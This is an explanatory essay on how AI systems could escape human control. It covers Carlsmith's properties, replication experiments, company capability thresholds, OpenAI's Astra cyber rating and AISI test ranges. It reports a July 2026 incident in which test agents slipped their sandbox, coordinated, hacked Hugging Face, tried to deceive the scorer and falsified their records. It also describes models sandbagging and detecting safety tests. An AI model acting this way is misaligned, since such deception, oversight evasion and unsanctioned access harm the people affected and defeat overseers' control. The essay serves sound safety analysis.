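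Companies use similar methods to train their models, so the models might share some flaws. Theft could make them even more alike. Christiano worries that thieves could take a powerful model or the methods for building it. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had access to much of their research. Theft could give defenders in another country a model as strong as the attacker's, but it could also put copies of the same misaligned system on both sides.

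Other AI would protect people best if it came from independent developers, its users had good reasons to trust it, and it was already guarding important systems when an attack began. A company's AI monitor offers much less protection when it is another copy of the system it monitors.

### Whether there is enough time

Christiano thinks a severe risk could arrive within 6 to 12 months. Steckler expects changes to the military and to industry to take much longer, and people to become more aware of the danger in the meantime. Their estimates concern different things, since software can improve in months but an army can take decades to replace its equipment. If AI improves quickly, the result could therefore be an extremely intelligent system that still has very few weapons or robots to use.

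Hardware also limits how fast a population could grow from a small start. Epoch has found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre doubles every seven months. At that rate, a site that could run 30,000 copies at first would take nearly eight years to reach 300 million through growth in hardware alone. It would take four years if effective compute, which includes better algorithms, grew tenfold a year, as Google DeepMind estimates. To reach hundreds of millions of copies within months, a swarm would have to run each copy with much less computing power or take over computers that people were already using.

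Researchers also disagree about how soon AI will be capable enough. In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave many more years to improve security. Christiano gave a one in three chance for a single year, well above Erdil's 20% for a period about twice as long.

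Christiano thinks people may waste whatever time they have. He said in Toronto that models can already recognise tests and change their behaviour to suit the tester, so tests might not reveal a problem. He told Patel that companies probably don't yet assess risk well enough to notice when things start going wrong. He would like developers to slow down now, until they have built the means to do so later. Karnofsky likewise expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions often have them too and still move from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

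The objection about time is strong against a takeover that depends on robot armies by the end of 2027, but weaker against one that works mainly through persuasion, money and access to systems people already rely on. Any delay also protects people only temporarily, and each year without better defences leaves less time to build them.

### Quality and quantity

Many copies would not be enough if each one were too limited. Today's leading models probably match the median person at most cognitive tasks, and companies can run huge numbers of them, but even a million copies could not do reliable research if they couldn't tell a good experiment from a faulty one. For Karnofsky's scenario, the copies would need to be closer to skilled professionals who can work for months without help, keep secrets and recover from mistakes. Above that level, more copies could make up for a lack of superintelligence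 in jobs that can be divided among them, such as earning money, searching software for flaws or talking to thousands of potential allies.

There is probably no fixed number of copies at which AI becomes dangerous, because the number needed would depend on how capable the AI is and how well prepared the defenders are. More copies or greater intelligence would not directly give the AI physical power, which it would still have to get from people or from machines that people had built.

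Many copies of human-level AI could also help develop smarter AI. Christiano's main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase both the "quality and quantity of labor" in AI research. Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* opens with the same idea, that human-level AI might quickly lead to tens of billions of superintelligences. If that happened, large numbers of merely human-level AIs would exist only briefly, and the most dangerous thing they could do might be to build AI smarter than themselves.

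## The capabilities an AI would need to escape human control

Karnofsky and Christiano both imagine AI that can do almost anything a skilled person can. An AI might need far fewer abilities to escape human control, because only some abilities help it hide, spread or resist correction. Researchers have tried to list and measure these abilities.

### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. It has three properties:

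- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from power over people. It could judge what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off about as well as a person could, and it uses such judgements in its plans.

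Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plans its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request is planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it produces the text to advance an objective.

None of these capabilities requires AGI or superintelligence. A machine that beat every human at hacking and strategy but could not write a decent novel would meet Carlsmith's threshold. He deliberately set the threshold low and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, partly because the tasks that bring power change as society and technology change.

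A group of systems can have these properties even if no member does. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the plans into tasks. Together the systems would pursue higher earnings, even though none of them does so by itself.

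Planning and strategic awareness matter because an AI with both could try to stop people from correcting it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not adapt to the cleanup. An AI without these two properties could likewise do a lot of harm, but people could correct it without having to outwit it.

Carlsmith also warns that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is going on, though driving might seem to require it. A list of the abilities needed for escape could be wrong in the same way.

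### Seven abilities and a verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) lists seven abilities relevant to loss of control: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It defines each by what a system does, so a machine can count as deceptive without being conscious.

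They concluded that AI systems at the time showed early signs of these abilities, but not enough to allow loss of control. Agents failed on long tasks, models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, and no system could combine several of the abilities over a long period in the real world. Later results have weakened all three reasons, some more than others.

Agentic capabilities are the skills an agent needs, such as delegating work and reaching goals despite obstacles. An AI without them might misbehave briefly, but it could not keep evading human control, because that takes many steps and people may block any of them. In February agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. They lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected events. By November METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours.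 A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half the time. The February figure was for reliable success, so the two are not directly comparable, and an escaping AI might get only one attempt. Even so, agents' failures on long tasks are much less reassuring than they were in February.

### Deception and theory of mind

Deception is behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including beliefs about the AI's own aims and actions. An AI that planned to escape would probably need it, because developers who knew about the plan could intervene before the AI was able to resist. By February researchers had produced fairly simple examples. A model told to reach a goal "at all costs" later made false statements about what it had done. Another AI, which had failed to reply while playing a game with people, claimed that it had been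 on the phone with its girlfriend.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic assessment of such experiments. It examined 19 studies, seven of which tested strategic deception, and six of those found some evidence of it. But most of the experiments told the model to pursue a goal in a way that encouraged deception, or strongly nudged it towards deception. They do not show how often a model would deceive people without such pressure, or whether the models tested were reasoning strategically or repeating patterns from their training.

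Theory of mind is the ability to infer what people believe and want and how they reason. To maintain a lie, an AI has to know what its listener already believes and is likely to check. Bengio and colleagues report no separate finding on this ability when they discuss loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues do not assess it. Theory of mind is also hard to separate from other abilities, since a system that reliably deceives or persuades people already shows some of it.

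Oversight evasion is the ability to get round or disable monitoring. By February it had appeared only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, but it matters a great deal because developers rely on monitoring to notice other problems.

### Situational awareness

A system with situational awareness can use information about itself, how people can modify it, and where it is running. This would let an AI behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Situational awareness resembles Carlsmith's strategic awareness but is narrower, since a model could recognise a test without understanding what it would gain from power.

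In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models were starting to show this ability reliably. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment, and considered doing badly on purpose so that OpenAI would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

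Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness "weakly implausible", the only one of their eight properties for which the evidence leans towards absence. Three studies found signs of it, and three, including the one with the strongest methods, found evidence against it. A model may recognise a public test because it saw the questions in training, which is different from the model knowing what it is or how it works. The rating could have changed to "weakly plausible" if the reviewers had scored the studies more generously.

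The studies also cover models only up to mid-2025. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a story from The Decoder listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Both findings can be right, because recognising a test takes less self-knowledge than Uuk and colleagues were looking for. Even this lesser ability is a problem for anyone who relies on the tests, because a model that only remembers what tests look like could behave better in them than in ordinary use.

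### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade people can get them to do what it can't do itself. Stix and colleagues warn that limits on an AI's permissions could fail if it manipulated poorly informed users into lifting them.

In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for persuasion "weakly plausible" on the basis of two studies. One was a randomised trial whose participants were too alike to represent people in general, and the other was an experiment on sabotage with people working under time pressure. Both studies predate the February report, so they cannot show whether AI has become more persuasive since then. They also do not settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right to predict that AI will not become much more persuasive than trained people.

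Average persuasiveness may be the wrong thing to measure, because an AI that talks to millions of people could look for the few who are easiest to convince, and Bostrom thought that one pliable helper would probably be enough.

### Replication and adaptation

Autonomous replication and adaptation is an AI's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself. People can switch off an AI that runs in one place, but they would have to find every copy to stop one that keeps copying itself.

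Bengio and colleagues found in February that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model had copied what researchers told it were its own code and weights (internal parameters) to a new server.

Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working AI model on it.

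| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. The six models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. But Air and colleagues also had a small version of Qwen copy itself, and it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

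The conditions were easy because each target had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model. They did not test the identity checks that had stopped earlier models. Their results therefore weaken the February finding about replication without overturning it. They also tested only whether models could replicate, not whether they would try to unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw success on its own replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it reported no model that tried to replicate unprompted.

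Researchers disagree about whether anyone would notice a model spreading. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because it takes so much computing power. Air and colleagues agree that it would leave traces, but point out that companies working with AI routinely move and run large models. They also found that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. Hintze's argument is therefore more reassuring for companies that monitor their computers closely.

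Hintze's own experiments deal with adaptation. A model that copies its weights exactly can spread but cannot evolve, because every copy is the same. He therefore studied tiny models that reproduce with errors. Each one writes out a program, its "genome", which trains a new model to write the same program. In each of three generations of 20 offspring, 14 or 15 were exact copies and the rest had fatal mutations. When he added a passage with no function to the genome, mutations in that passage survived and passed to later generations.

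Five of the nine flagship models he tested could write a program for such a replicator, but none of the 18 smaller models he ran on local computers could. The replicators have at most about 1.2 million parameters and can do little except reproduce. Reproducing by teaching offspring is still too expensive for a large model, and in his test the offspring learned only part of what the parent knew. Today's leading models are therefore unlikely to adapt by evolving, although an agent could still adapt by changing its plans or rewriting its tools.

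### Combining the abilities

An AI that can do each part of an escape may still fail to do them all in a row. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on Air and colleagues' first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If it had one attempt at each and the results were independent, it would get through all three about one time in 1,000. Modest improvements on each target would quickly raise the overall success rate. A system with a 50% chance at each would get through all three one time in eight.

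The strongest evidence that AI can combine these abilities in the real world is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after communicating and collaborating with one another, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, studied the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system.

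The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its deeper worry is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says the uncertainty is not evidence that AI will remain controllable. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its view is not fully independent of the February report's.

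The incident weakens the claim that AI cannot combine the relevant abilities outside a laboratory. But people stopped the agents, so the hardest part of an escape, surviving a determined effort to regain control, remains untested. The February verdict may therefore still be correct for the public models of December, but it now depends less on what AI cannot do and more on the people and defences AI would face.

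### What laboratory experiments can show

Uuk and colleagues asked whether each study measured the ability it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers scored the studies separately and settled differences by majority vote.

| Property | Results for | Results against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
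| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in scoring) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

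"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of losing control. No study received the top rating for showing that its result would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps no responsible study could, because a fully realistic test of escape would require researchers to let an AI escape.

Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential papers, and papers that find nothing attract less attention, so their selection probably favoured alarming results. That makes the lack of any stronger rating more notable. But the replication rating was out of date when the review appeared, because it rests on two studies from 2025 and does not include Air and colleagues' results.

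A model that can do something dangerous may have little tendency to do it. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven leading models routine work as administrators of a simulated computer system. In some runs, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it failed too many tasks. They looked for power-seeking, such as a model giving itself access it did not need, and found it at rates from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. When they told models to seek power, their method detected every case, so it was probably not missing obvious examples. Other problems, such as gaming the tests and resisting changes to goals, were more common.

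Low rates in routine work are reassuring about that work, but they are weaker evidence of how a model behaves under unusual pressure or when it recognises a test. Even a rate well below 5% would produce many incidents if millions of people used the model, though most would be minor.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues explain why nobody can yet say how much of each ability is dangerous. If researchers knew, developers could stop when a model reached that level.

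Experts disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control. Stix and colleagues compared the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both listed deception, self-replication, situational awareness and AI research. The safety report also listed persuasion, theory of mind and hacking, while the code also listed tendencies such as power-seeking. The 2026 safety report's table of seven capabilities omits AI research and hacking, but Bengio and colleagues do not present the table as complete.

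Experts also divide the abilities differently. Some consider self-replication essential to the risk from autonomous replication and adaptation, while others think an AI could be dangerous without it. Google DeepMind researchers first grouped deception about a model's alignment with persuasion, then treated it separately a year later.

Companies measure different things even for a single ability. Anthropic defined one threshold for AI research as the ability to fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. Google DeepMind's threshold was whether AI had already made AI development substantially faster than in the past. A model could meet either threshold without meeting the other, and neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control.

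Combinations of abilities are even harder to assess. A model with moderate skill at both deception and hacking might be more dangerous than one that excels at hacking but cannot deceive. Companies usually set thresholds for each ability separately, and Stix and colleagues found no agreed way to combine them.

### Three degrees of loss of control

A threshold also depends on what it is meant to prevent. Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control, which range from small mishaps to permanent catastrophe, cover events that require very different abilities:

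- Deviation: in one case, an AI coding tool deleted a company's entire database after the user had told it not to change anything. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control: in one fictional scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People finally take the systems offline.
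- Strict loss of control: an AI causes human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios, most of them too vague for a cost estimate. They plotted twelve, of which eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict. Because none was a deviation, they do not count deviation as loss of control.

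The severity of an incident is a poor guide to how capable the AI is. An AI with permission to change files needs hardly any of the seven abilities to delete a database, but it would need several to resist being removed from a power grid. The Hugging Face breach was probably a deviation, because people contained it, even though the agents used more of the relevant abilities than a careless coding tool does.

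Stix and colleagues add that a highly capable system with broad access could cause a disaster without being misaligned, because nobody can guarantee it won't malfunction. They think such an event would become very likely once society depended on such systems. The argument is theoretical and is stronger for bounded loss of control than for strict loss of control. As Carlsmith's comparison with radioactive contamination suggests, people can usually stop a faulty machine more easily than one that is working against them.

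### Loss of control in a legal definition of superintelligence

Lawmakers have to write definitions before researchers agree on them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Under its definition, an artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

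- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The bill therefore defines superintelligence partly by whether humans could lose control of an AI, even if they never do. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it excludes an AI that far surpasses humans at everything but cannot modify itself. It could include an AI that only matches people at most tasks, which many researchers would call an AGI, if that AI might rewrite itself to avoid oversight.

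The definition suits a law meant to find dangerous systems, but it is less useful for asking whether superintelligence would threaten human control, because it already includes that threat.

The bill, however, does not require superintelligence for loss of control. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of seven things, including an AI that behaves "contrary to its instruction", so it covers behavior that Stix and colleagues exclude as deviation. The definition would include the coding tool that deleted a database and, read literally, a chatbot that wrote 200 words when its user had asked for 100.

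The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026. Its testing requirement would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approved a different definition. By Jared Kaplan's account, that threshold would exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

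## OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking and the models that reached it

Researchers have not agreed on how much of each ability is dangerous, but companies that release new models every few months still have to choose a limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company would have to take new precautions.

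Such a threshold marks where precautions begin, which may be far below the point where AI could take over. OpenAI bases its thresholds on the risk of "severe harm", by which it means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A country could suffer harm on that scale and still govern itself.

### How three companies set their thresholds

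OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

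In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With nobody guiding it, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.
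- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for some abilities that relate more directly to escape than hacking does, such as a model copying itself, resisting shutdown or undermining safeguards. It calls these "research categories", meaning that it is still learning to measure them or has not fully worked out their dangers. It has a formal threshold for hacking but not for most of the seven abilities that Bengio and colleagues link to loss of control.

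Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. Despite the name, these levels are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. Some concern misuse, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, while others concern misalignment and AI that does AI research. In an April 2026 update to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields.

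The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The newer threshold for AI research refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, whereas an earlier one referred to entry-level researchers' work. Anthropic clarified the newer threshold's wording in April. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

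A company could therefore be near one threshold and far from the other. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the change. This is close to the twofold threshold but far from the fivefold one. The comparison is rough because METR and OpenAI measure from different starting dates.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older policy required safeguards at each level and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide them. The current policy emphasizes regular risk reports, outside reviewers and recommendations for the whole industry.

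### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

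On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also wrote a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

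Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a web page that could run commands on a visitor's computer, and a separate attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since the published examples cover only a few products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may only disagree about how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened".

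OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after an incident in July, and it held back larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest run on August 28, four days before announcing the rating. OpenAI itself judged the new safeguards adequate, and it released Astra on September 3 with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

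One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse. In tests, it refused 91.5% of requests written to get round its safety training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

### The UK institute's test network

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for AI models to attack. On December 1, it published outside evidence about both models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

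AISI's earlier networks each contained a deliberately weak route for a model to find. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitated a small, poorly defended company. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through it. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

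Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model began on a machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI told the model this goal but nothing about how to reach it.

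| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

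A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. The low cost matters even then, because an attacker could afford many attempts. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000.

The test also had several features that made it easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them.
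- Nobody was defending the network. It had automatic protection, but no security team or AI to investigate alarms and remove the intruder.
- A badly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones.
- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
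- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' systems.

The router fault is the strongest reason for doubt, because it let the models skip a stage that might have stopped them. The lack of defenders is less unrealistic than it sounds. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tested two critical infrastructure organisations by breaking into them. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the testers gained high-level control at both, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. If the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, as Air and colleagues report, a 15-hour attack would finish before the typical company detected it.

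The models might do much worse against a team that was watching for attacks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored almost the same at evading detection, 52% compared with 51%.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second condition best, because the models were given only a goal and had to devise their own way of reaching it. The results do not show that either model could break into every network.

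### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AISI had told the models to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

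The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet, but they could install software from an internal store. They discovered they could use the store to leave one another messages and get online.

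Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes the test, which led them to believe the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

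About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked, though OpenAI had at first said they were after the answers. They got into several of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. By July 19, the agents had also gained full control of a computer cluster at OpenAI, and a security alert there finally led the company to stop them.

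The whole effort was useless even for cheating, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

### Acting outside instructions

Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues think these agents joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

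This is strong evidence that an agent can understand a limit and still ignore it, but weaker evidence that AI has gaining power as a goal. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they sought access and passwords because these seemed useful for that. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and some recorded commands were false in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, but people would have read the same records.

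The investigation covered only July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, although Wijk and colleagues say they marked any important removals. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says its normal set-up can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

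People had missed earlier warnings, too. One team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not realise what the agents had been doing.

Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI later set traps in the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems again. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But AISI found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they rely on.

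The problem extends beyond OpenAI. During one of AISI's tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI traced the incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack.

OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, was rated only High. OpenAI had already warned in its framework that models at the High level might get round the barriers and monitoring meant to contain them, which would weaken its ability to manage every other risk. The Critical rating therefore came too late to be the first warning of this kind of behaviour.

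### Systems within reach

According to OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical threshold could threaten military and industrial systems, as well as OpenAI's own infrastructure. AISI has tested models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system of the kind that runs physical equipment. A version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break into it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

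Many real devices are poorly protected. In November, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported new flaws in internet-connected devices and described them as a sign of continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An AI that could exploit such flaws might be able to interrupt essential services such as electricity, water or hospital care.

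How far an AI got by hacking would vary greatly from place to place. A single break-in does not give access to every power station, because operators use different equipment and some of it is not connected to the internet. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) also cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones.

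### What defenders gain

The same abilities help people protect these systems. AI that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face first notice the July intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers and reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which would usually have taken days. Defenders can also use models like Astra to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks.

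Safeguards against misuse can hinder this work. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, the models' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, but an organisation without such an arrangement could lose time during an attack.

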